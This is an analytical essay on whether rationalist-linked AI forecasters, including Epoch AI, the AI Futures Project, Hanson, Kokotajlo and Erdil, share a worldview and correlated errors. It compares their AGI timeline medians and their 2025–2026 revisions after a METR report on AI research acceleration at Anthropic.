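# Disagreement among rationalist-linked AI forecasters and the charge that they think alike

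## The charge, the two replies and the forecasters involved

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability and what will follow. The milestone is usually some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Much of the best-known forecasting comes from people with ties to the rationalist community, a network that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. This community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The homogeneity critique is that these forecasters share one worldview, so their forecasts tend to be wrong together and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Opponents of the critique usually reply either that the forecasters disagree widely or that a forecast's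 origin has no bearing on its truth.

Many of the forecasters would not call themselves rationalists. "Rationalist-linked" is the looser term for anyone connected to the community through history, funding, colleagues or readership.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2070. In conversation people shorten it to the median, here 2034, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two people with the same median can disagree widely about the chance of AGI in the next two years, and that early chance probably matters most to a government deciding whether to prepare. Two people can also seem to disagree only because they define AGI differently, for example as a system that codes as well as an engineer or as one that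 could run the economy.

A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. "Fast" means months to a few years, and "slow" means decades. Much of the argument is about the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and so speeds up the next improvement. Timelines and takeoff speeds can vary independently. A forecaster might expect human-level AI soon, followed by slow progress through experiments, factories and regulation, or might expect it late, followed by a very fast takeoff.

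Few people outside the AI companies can make such estimates well. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research nonprofit Epoch AI, says in its *What is Epoch?* (2025) that this is why the organisation exists. By default, he writes, policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get only a "limited and delayed view" of the technology, and he knows of no other organisation in Epoch's niche. He has an interest in saying so, but the list of people who use Epoch's work supports his claim. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) lists briefings for members of the US Congress, Capitol Hill staff and the UK's AI directorate, along with citations by the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency. In a testimonial in the same review, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder close to effective altruism, says that AI timelines are a key crux for its AI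 grants and that Epoch's reports often supply the numbers.

The AI Futures Project, a much smaller nonprofit, reaches people by writing scenarios instead. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 story of a dangerous run-up to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group proposed slowing AI development so that superintelligence does not arrive before 2040. If these two groups are wrong in the same way, the mistake reaches grant budgets and congressional briefings, and few outsiders have the data to catch it.

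### The charge

The bluntest version of the charge comes from inside the community. A pseudonymous LessWrong contributor wrote that views on AGI look "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from their social networks and popular writing instead of reasoning their way to them. The contributor did not think AGI was special in this respect, arguing that few people can build a worldview alone and most get theirs from an intellectual scene. In this account, a scene has a handful of thinkers who produce the ideas, a wider circle that develops and acts on them, places to meet and sometimes jobs. Its members feel free to ignore outsiders who reject their premises. The contributor counted that as a benefit because it gives strange ideas time to mature, but it could also let a group stay wrong for a long time.

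In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) writes that many people in AI safety, rationalism and effective altruism have "coalesced around" three views, which he calls the superintelligence perspective. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, speeding up its own development. They expect this to quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. They also expect those systems to transform the world very shortly after arriving, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams leans towards scepticism about the speed and scale of these changes, but he thinks people who hold this perspective are right about the direction, and he warns that he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument.

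Williams's account therefore fits awkwardly with the homogeneity critique. He says "many", and when he lists responsible sceptics he links to an essay by the economist Robin Hanson and an interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch. All three are rationalist-linked. Some of the best-informed opposition to the superintelligence perspective comes from the network that produced it, so either the network is more varied than its critics allow or little of the debate happens outside it.

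Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, make a broader accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they treat the seven as one bundle. At the event behind Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the bundle contains "two schools of thought", the accelerationists and the doomers. In Torres's account, the two differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody, and share a vision of digital minds, space colonies and immortality. Torres's evidence is largely about intellectual lineage and social ties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices for years with the Centre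 for Effective Altruism.

Gebru and Torres are mostly concerned with values. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as tracing the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Even if that history is right, it doesn't help predict whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060. But it does bear on the reply that the forecasters disagree with each other. Torres has already treated a dispute over human extinction as a disagreement within the bundle, so a difference of a few decades over dates won't persuade anyone who accepts that grouping.

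One long-standing member of effective altruism, drawing on experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020, suggested how the sameness might arise. Organisations hire people who share their values because such people work together smoothly, funders back people who think as they do, and staff move among the same few institutions. Shallow disagreement is welcome because it reassures everyone that criticism works, but disagreement about fundamentals makes a person look slow or disloyal. The writer admitted that the evidence was thin, consisting of personal impressions and surveys. In one 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong), compared with about a quarter of academic philosophers. If this account is right, members of a homogeneous group would sincerely report that they argue with each other all the time.

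One reader commented on the LessWrong post that the charge of correlated views seemed "difficult to disprove" and asked, "What is the claim here?" The question was a good one because the critique contains two claims that people conflate.

- **The forecasters hold the same opinions.** Anyone can check this by measuring the spread, that is, how far apart forecasts of the same quantity lie, and comparing it with the spread in other groups.
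- **The forecasters' errors are shared.** Whatever each of them predicts, part of the mistake is common to all, and averaging their forecasts will not remove it.

Forecasters can make the same error whether or not their forecasts agree. Suppose one forecaster says 2032 and another says 2050, and both take their estimate of the pace of progress from a single dataset that overstates it. Both forecasts are then too early. Now suppose two forecasters both say 2040, one from trends in computing power and the other from the history of earlier technologies. Their errors may have little in common. The critics' conclusion that agreement among these forecasters is weak evidence depends on shared error, but nearly everything they cite for it concerns shared opinions and social ties.

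### The replies

The LessWrong post that complained of correlated views mainly praised Epoch as an exception. Its author wrote that Epoch had built its own intellectual scene, with its own thinkers and beliefs: long timelines, slow takeoff, eventual explosive economic growth, optimism about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and worry about overregulation. The author contrasted it with two older clusters. The one around LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts a high probability on catastrophe and wants to pause or stop AI development. The one around the safety groups Redwood Research and METR and the AI company Anthropic works on practical safety techniques alongside the labs. The author added that most people within each cluster disagree on many important questions.

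This is the friendliest form of the reply from disagreement, and a commenter quickly found its weak point. The commenter wrote that Epoch's ideas were not new but "a new package of positions" on questions that had come mostly from the cluster around MIRI and LessWrong. Members of a group can disagree widely about the answers while one small circle chooses the questions, and a shared mistake could lie in that choice.

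Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu give the same reply, but as opponents of the AI safety community. They are former Epoch researchers who now run Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work environments and training data with the aim of automating the whole economy. Critics tell them that this work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain in response that there is no standard argument to answer and "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". Coming from opponents, this is some evidence of variety, but they go on at once to say that the community does have a central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they spend the rest of the essay on the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay is also about the case for catastrophe, and people could lack a standard argument for doom and still share a standard picture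 of how fast AI improves.

Ozy Brennan makes the reply about origins most clearly, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one item in the bundle as believing all of them, though many effective altruists worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan argues that Torres can dismiss the whole bundle only because Torres opposes technological progress as such. "Everyone else has to consider specific ideas", such as how likely advanced AI is this century and how dangerous it would be. In philosophical terms, Brennan is accusing Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. That accusation seems fair against someone who calls a forecast false because a rationalist made it, but less obviously fair against someone who says only that agreement among five rationalists does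 not amount to five separate pieces of evidence.

Brennan defends rationalism but also concedes a good part of the critics' first claim, which is more than defenders of the forecasters usually do. Brennan agrees that the forecasters share assumptions, if not dates. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly and that AI is among the technologies that matter most to it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as seen by a medieval peasant, who would notice first that both parties believe in elections. Brennan adds that people who mostly talk to others with the same outlook easily miss the controversial assumptions behind it.

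### The forecasters and their ties

Robin Hanson's connection is the oldest. He and Yudkowsky were the two main authors of Overcoming Bias when it began in November 2006, according to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong. In March 2009 Yudkowsky used his own posts to start LessWrong. Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, kept Overcoming Bias and turned it into his personal blog, according to LessWrong's entry *Robin Hanson*. He expects human-level AI much later than most people in the other two groups do. But he is hard to describe as an outsider, since the effective altruist who wrote about sameness in the movement listed him next to Yudkowsky among its most admired thinkers.

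Seven people, including Sevilla, Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn, founded Epoch AI in April 2022 under the name Epoch. In their Effective Altruism Forum post *Announcing Epoch*, they said they aimed to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They named grantmakers first among the people they hoped to inform. They also said they were working closely with Open Philanthropy and with Rethink Priorities, an effective-altruist research group that was Epoch's legal and financial sponsor.

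Funding has followed the same channels. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have given about $600,000 each. Epoch has many clients outside this world, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and the hedge fund Bridgewater, and says it keeps editorial control over what it publishes. In January 2026 its board consisted of Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson both wrote AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy.

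The AI Futures Project has closer rationalist ties. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, a forecasting group, and later worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and then OpenAI. He quit OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The project's research leads are Thomas Larsen, who once did safety research at MIRI, and Eli Lifland, who ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting tournament. Other staff came from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and from EA Funds. The project lists its main funders as one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Epoch.

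The project's most visible link to the rationalist community is Scott Alexander, an early regular contributor to LessWrong. In *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, a post on his widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he was helping with the group's blog and would move most of his AI writing there for a while.

The rival camps also use each other's work. Lifland says in Epoch's 2025 review that his team used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, to set the recent rate of software progress in its model of timelines and takeoff. Sevilla has said that *AI 2027* relies heavily on Epoch's work and that he disagrees with the paper's perspective. A measurement error in the index would therefore affect a forecast that Sevilla rejects. But sharing data is good practice, and two groups that disagree after reading the same data are at least not copying each other's conclusions.

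### The Mechanize departure

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize. A fourth employee left Epoch with them. Stuart Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported for Fortune that social media users were attacking Besiroglu and questioning Epoch's integrity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers felt that AI safety money had paid to train people who would now speed up AI. One suggested that organisations should hire for shared values. Another answered that a forecasting group that hires only people who believe in short timelines will publish forecasts that reflect that belief.

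LessWrong readers were divided over the dissent. Several praised Epoch's research. One had once enjoyed Barnett's contrarian posts but now found their framing more confusing than useful. The original poster replied that outsiders often say this about rationalism. Another reader found it hard to respect an organisation "so obviously wrong about the most important factors" of its subject. A third listened to a three-hour interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, granted that they made excellent points about bottlenecks, and concluded that they had talked themselves into long timelines so that they could work on an exciting project. A fourth reported pressure against short timelines at Epoch, describing its culture as a "disgust reaction" to such claims.

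A comment thread is a small, self-selected sample, so it can't show much about the community as a whole. It does contain an example of dismissing a forecast because of the forecasters' motives. Rationalists dislike this reasoning in their critics, but here it was aimed at dissenters within their own community. The threads also show that dissent had social consequences. Evidence that it cost dissenters funding is harder to find. Coefficient Giving granted Epoch $8.5 million in the month of the Mechanize announcement and made its largest grant to Epoch eighteen months later.

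The episode also shows why it is misleading to attribute a single opinion to Epoch. Sevilla wrote during the dispute that his views differed from those of his employees and of the company, and that he valued a "plurality of views" because it helps Epoch work out what will happen. Epoch takes no official position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good, and its staff disagree about both. Its co-founder Hobbhahn left to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive scheming, while another co-founder, Besiroglu, left to work on automating the economy. The LessWrong post named four people as the source of Epoch's distinctive outlook, and three of them now work at Mechanize. Forecasts cited as "Epoch's long timelines" are usually Erdil's or Barnett's, and neither has worked at Epoch since 2025.

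## How far apart the published timelines are

Measuring the spread requires checking what each person's forecast was about, because forecasters rarely answer the same question. Three of them did in November 2023, in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue that Habryka, who runs LessWrong, held with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy; Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch.

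### One question, three answers

Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or 2027, 2036 and 2063. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, yet Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians differed by a factor of ten.

Cotra and Kokotajlo worked from the same model, which Cotra had drafted and Tom Davidson had extended. It reduces the question to how much computing power ("compute") it takes to train a transformative AI and when developers will have that much. It treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Kokotajlo said he compared about half a dozen approaches in 2020, including polls of AI scientists, stock prices and Robin Hanson's method, and found the others worse.

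They disagreed about the inputs. Kokotajlo thought the compute requirement was a few powers of ten lower than Cotra did. He put less trust in comparisons with the human brain, and he doubted that AI needs much practice on long tasks, such as running a company, where feedback can take months. Cotra's original report had leaned towards training on longer tasks, which takes more compute. Kokotajlo guessed that 100 trillion snippets of ordinary prediction plus at most 100 million long tasks, each lasting about twelve days, would probably be enough. By 2023 Cotra mostly agreed with him on both points. She still expected more tinkering than he did, because models were easy to fool and poor at learning from examples in their prompts, and because useful products had arrived about two years later than she had imagined.

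Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong about how fast companies would move, which he called the planning fallacy, but he thought correcting for it would add a few years at most to his timeline. Developers can scale up for a few years by spending more on existing chips, but after that they need the semiconductor industry to grow faster. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after.

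Erdil disagreed for different reasons. He distrusted arguments that lead to wild conclusions, especially on Habryka's other question, about when humanity will use a thousand times more energy than now. He also expected unforeseen problems to slow progress, and he saw little sign that models were getting better at transferring skills between domains. All three said that a big improvement in this ability would shorten their timelines.

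When pressed for numbers, Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think something like Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. He said he would agree with Cotra on the remote-work question if he thought the model was basically right. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would default to much longer timescales.

Some arithmetic shows how far a doubt of that size can move a median. Write F(t) for the probability that AI reaches the milestone within t years, and w for the weight a forecaster gives the compute model. Then:

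F(t) = w × F_model(t) + (1 − w) × F_other(t)

Suppose the model gets Erdil's 50% weight and, for illustration, gives an 85% probability by year 40, while the alternative gives 15%. The mixture then gives 42.5% + 7.5% = 50% by year 40, so its median is 40 years. The model's own median could still be Cotra's 13 years. At year 13 the model would give 50%, and if the alternative gave 5%, the mixture would give 27.5%. With equal weights, the median always falls where the two probabilities add up to 100%, which is far out in the model's tail if the alternative is slow.

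So Erdil and Cotra could report medians of 40 and 13 years while disagreeing only about how far to trust one model. For a government planning for 2036, that would be the difference between odds of about one in four and one in two, which is real but a good deal smaller than the gap between the medians suggests.

### Epoch's two poles

In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett recorded an episode of Epoch's podcast about why they disagreed. Barnett introduced them as roughly the opposite extremes of opinion within Epoch. In Epoch's internal forecasting exercises, he was usually at or near the aggressive end, and Erdil was the most conservative.

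Erdil and Barnett chose as their milestone economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running, in the US or perhaps the world. Erdil's median was 30 to 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett added that he was still less aggressive than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Erdil estimated that the gap between Amodei and Barnett was about as large as the gap between Barnett and himself.

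Erdil expected a long wait because AI had progressed slowly at abilities that matter economically, such as carrying out a plan, adapting when it fails and doing simple tasks competently. Models had gone from hopeless to superb at mathematics and competitive programming within five years, but an AI that had read countless walkthroughs of a Pokémon game still needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave. He also argued that these everyday skills should be the hard ones for AI. People differ little in them, probably because evolution has already optimized them heavily, which would leave AI with more to match. Human ability varies far more in chess, where computers needed about 100,000 times more effective compute to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion.

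Erdil shortened his median timeline for AI to automate remote work from 40 years to 30, mainly because he expected AI revenue to grow faster. In 2023 he had thought that leading AI companies might take ten years to reach yearly revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 he expected them to reach it around 2028 or 2029. Barnett asked why he didn't "update all the way" if every revision went in the same direction. Erdil answered that he had not revised often enough to suspect a bias. He said that before studying AI, he might have put economic growth of 30% a year some 200 years away. Barnett had once expected it late in this century, and both had since moved their forecasts earlier.

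Erdil's median was also rather imprecise. That spring he appeared with Tamay Besiroglu on a podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). But in an essay written soon after *AI 2027* came out, he put full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and noted that many of his Epoch colleagues expected it much sooner.

### Hanson's century

Hanson is the outlier among rationalist-linked forecasters. His method, which he described in 2012 in *AI Progress Estimate*, began with the probability-related parts of AI, which he knew best. He guessed that they had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He then asked other researchers about their own subfields. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, most put progress below 10%, and only one, working in the slowest subfield, had seen it speed up.

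Robin Hanson estimates the time to human-level AI by extrapolating from past progress. If twenty years cover 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 years, and if they cover 5%, it takes 400. In a 2019 interview published by AI Impacts as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of constant speed. If a field has covered 10% in twenty years, the remaining 90% takes another 180 years at the same pace, but less than 40 if the pace doubles every decade from then on. The choice of respondents matters about as much. Other researchers later asked a larger and more systematic sample this kind of question. Those respondents reported more acceleration, and the same extrapolation gave 36 years, compared with 372 for Hanson's informal group.

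Hanson gives his most precise date in *When will computers be smarter than humans*, where he put his median at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years and offered to bet on it. The page is undated, but he names GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news, which places it around 2022. In a public debate in 2024, he still thought it "not at all crazy" that people would be better than AI at some jobs in 2100. Both statements predate the coding agents that changed many minds in 2026.

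Hanson gave two reasons for 2150. The first was his own experience. In 1983 he left graduate school for Silicon Valley because AI demonstrations had convinced him that human-level AI was near, and he spent nine years learning that it wasn't. He wrote that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. The second reason was that AI earned so little. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He would worry when AI's share of income became large, but so far it had been tiny and slow to rise.

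Erdil knew this argument and did not adopt its conclusion. On the podcast with Besiroglu, he said that extrapolating the automated share of the economy, as Hanson likes to do, gives an answer of centuries. He raised this against people who thought a trend line led straight to 2027, since no trend measures full automation directly. Extrapolating the growth rate of a similar quantity, AI revenue, now supports short timelines instead. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put Anthropic's revenue growth at an annualised 8,400%, a trend that would soon run into the size of the world economy. Nobody expects that to continue, but Hanson's measure no longer supports long timelines by itself.

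### A year of revisions at the AI Futures Project

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave the AI Futures Project a reputation for predicting one date. The team later added a note to explain that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year when the distribution has a long right tail, because the years after the peak can hold more than half of the probability.

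During 2025, forecasters generally moved their timelines later. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded a video explaining why, but by the time he published it, opinion had moved back toward shorter timelines. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

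Most of the change came from one measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this "time horizon" was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its method and tested new models, Kokotajlo settled on 4 months and Lifland on 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated research was near.

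By August the group had another method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assumed that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, grows exponentially once one is subtracted from it. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the Automated Coder level at 20x, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

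Kokotajlo's five-month figure started from surveys of Anthropic staff, which pointed to about 3.6 months. He lengthened it because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought growth was slower. Using 3.6 months in the same calculation gives late 2027, so deferring to colleagues made the result about half a year later. This figure was one input to one method. The three forecasters' overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

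Between December and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecasts about two years earlier and stayed about two years apart. Their distributions differed more at the late end. They reached a 10% chance of an Automated Coder within five months of each other, in January and June 2027, but Kokotajlo reached 90% in April 2030 and Lifland only in October 2070.

The gap between the medians then closed in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. SAR is a harder milestone than Automated Coder, so Lifland's forecast had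 moved by more than two years in twelve weeks.

### The forecasts side by side

The last row of the table comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a late-November podcast episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil. Years in parentheses are the forecasters' own figures, counted from the date they spoke.

| Source and date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
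| Hanson, about 2022 | Hanson | Human-level AI | About 2150 | None stated |
| *AI Timelines*, Nov 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 (4 years) | None stated |
| | Cotra | Same | 2036 (13 years) | None stated |
| | Erdil | Same | 2063 (40 years) | None stated |
| Erdil and Barnett, Mar 2025 | Barnett | Economic growth above 5% a year | 2035–2040 (10–15 years) | None stated |
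| | Erdil | Same | 2055–2060 (30–35 years) | None stated |
| | Erdil | AI can do any remote job | About 2055 (30 years) | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, Dec 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
| | Lifland | Same | Early 2032 | Same |
| AI Futures Project, Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Same |
| | Lifland | Same | Mid-2030 | Same |
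| Lifland and colleagues, Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Nov 2027 | Same |
| | Halstead | Same | Jan 2029 | Same |
| | Lifland | Same | Jan 2030 | Same |
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, Nov 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | None stated |

The medians in the table span more than 120 years, but this means very little because the milestones differ so much. Someone could expect the Automated Coder in 2028 and growth above 5% in 2040 without contradicting anyone in the table.

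One person can give very different dates for different milestones. Barnett gave 10 to 15 years for 5% growth but 20 or slightly more for 30% growth, since he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would produce it. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, separates what AI can do from what people use it for. On Astral Codex Ten he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions* (2026) he added a naive median of ten years for the technology to spread, since personal computers took about twenty. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median. She defined full automation of AI research as the point where firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, and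 admitted that a different percentage would give a different date.

Some of the timelines are also conditional. In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and in November it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland could expect SAR in 2027 without such a slowdown and still bet against it if he expected governments to step in.

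Comparing only forecasts of the same milestone gives fewer but better comparisons. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's timelines differed by a factor of ten in 2023, Erdil's and Barnett's by a factor of two or three in 2025, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's by about two years in August 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* makes a more systematic comparison, tracking fifteen published forecasts of one milestone, the automation of most cognitive labour, from 2023 to April 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast is at the early end, Besiroglu's and Erdil's are at the late end, and Hanson's is not included. Most of the forecasts come from individuals, and one comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

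### Shared evidence or imitation

A METR report triggered the November convergence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on unusually deep access to the company. As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3x to 3x unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

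In their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%, even on Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Forecasters who see something they thought so unlikely ought to change their minds, and if several see it at once, they ought to do so together. So far this looks like ordinary learning, and Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest single source of their revision.

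The problem is that much of the convergence depends on one company and one team of evaluators. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its top-level conclusions, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Nobody outside could check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate. The forecasters who revised in November were, reasonably, mostly trusting METR's judgement rather than weighing the data themselves.

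The six forecasting methods that Lifland and colleagues list add little independent evidence, because most of them start from Anthropic's self-reports or from METR's assessment of Anthropic. An error there would push most of the dates the same way. Most of the methods give SAR in 2027, and one gives mid-2028. One method extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, another extends the speed-up that staff report, and a third extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now does. Another combines reported speed-ups with Epoch's capability index, and another keeps only those runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate. The last, Davidson's toy model, assumes that the software feedback loop takes hold.

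In August, three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and the group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Twelve weeks later, the group was working out why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about agreement between forecasts.

Some of the forecasters also appear to influence each other directly. Cotra, who had joined METR but did not work on its assessment, published her interpretation of it a day later. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own revision. The people in this exchange read each other's drafts and borrow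 each other's parameters, and one of them sat on Epoch's board that January.

That could be copying, but the comments on a draft could as easily have caught mistakes. The best evidence on the direction of influence is Kokotajlo's doubling time from August, when deference moved him, the boldest forecaster, towards his more cautious colleagues. That narrowed the spread without making the group more extreme. Shared evidence probably explains most of November's movement, because the trigger was so specific and the surprise so large. Imitation may explain part of the speed, but the available record can't separate the two much further.

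### Those who did not follow

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a well-known rationalist who worries a great deal about superintelligence, but his timelines are not as short as the AI Futures Project's. On 9 November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that the METR report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) Nine days later, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if SAR had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028.

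Mowshowitz suspected that many of the revisions were late corrections. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace for months and that people should not have needed METR to believe them. If so, the forecasters suddenly agreed partly because the news came from METR, which they trust more than the companies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further than almost anyone, warning of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, Cotra had described Christiano's timelines as about the same as hers or a little longer.

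The most detailed objection came from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he later thought people were reading too much into them. He pointed out that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that excels at everything. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

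Tadepalli also proposed a rival cause, faster growth in the compute used for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a big part of the explanation, but it had not ruled out experimental compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Doubling experimental compute relative to trend would by itself speed up progress by about 1.24x. Tadepalli took that figure from Greenblatt's model, which he had also used in his earlier, more favourable explainer, so even his dissent relied on a shared model.

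Tadepalli's strongest argument concerns staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic employees had given theirs with emoji in informal Slack polls, and by October the figure had reached 12x. Tadepalli had earlier used a lower figure, 7x, and calculated that if it were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. He doubted its staff would accept that trade. OpenAI had asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which by his method imply a speedup of only about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress about 1.10x to 1.12x as fast.

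He expected the true figure to be somewhat higher. Multiplying his two effects gives roughly 1.4x, near the bottom of METR's range. So a sceptic can accept METR's estimate of the total and dispute only how much of it comes from AI, and the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on that split. Tadepalli added that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals in public models although its research automation looked weaker than Anthropic's, which is odd if automation determines who leads. He called people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric".

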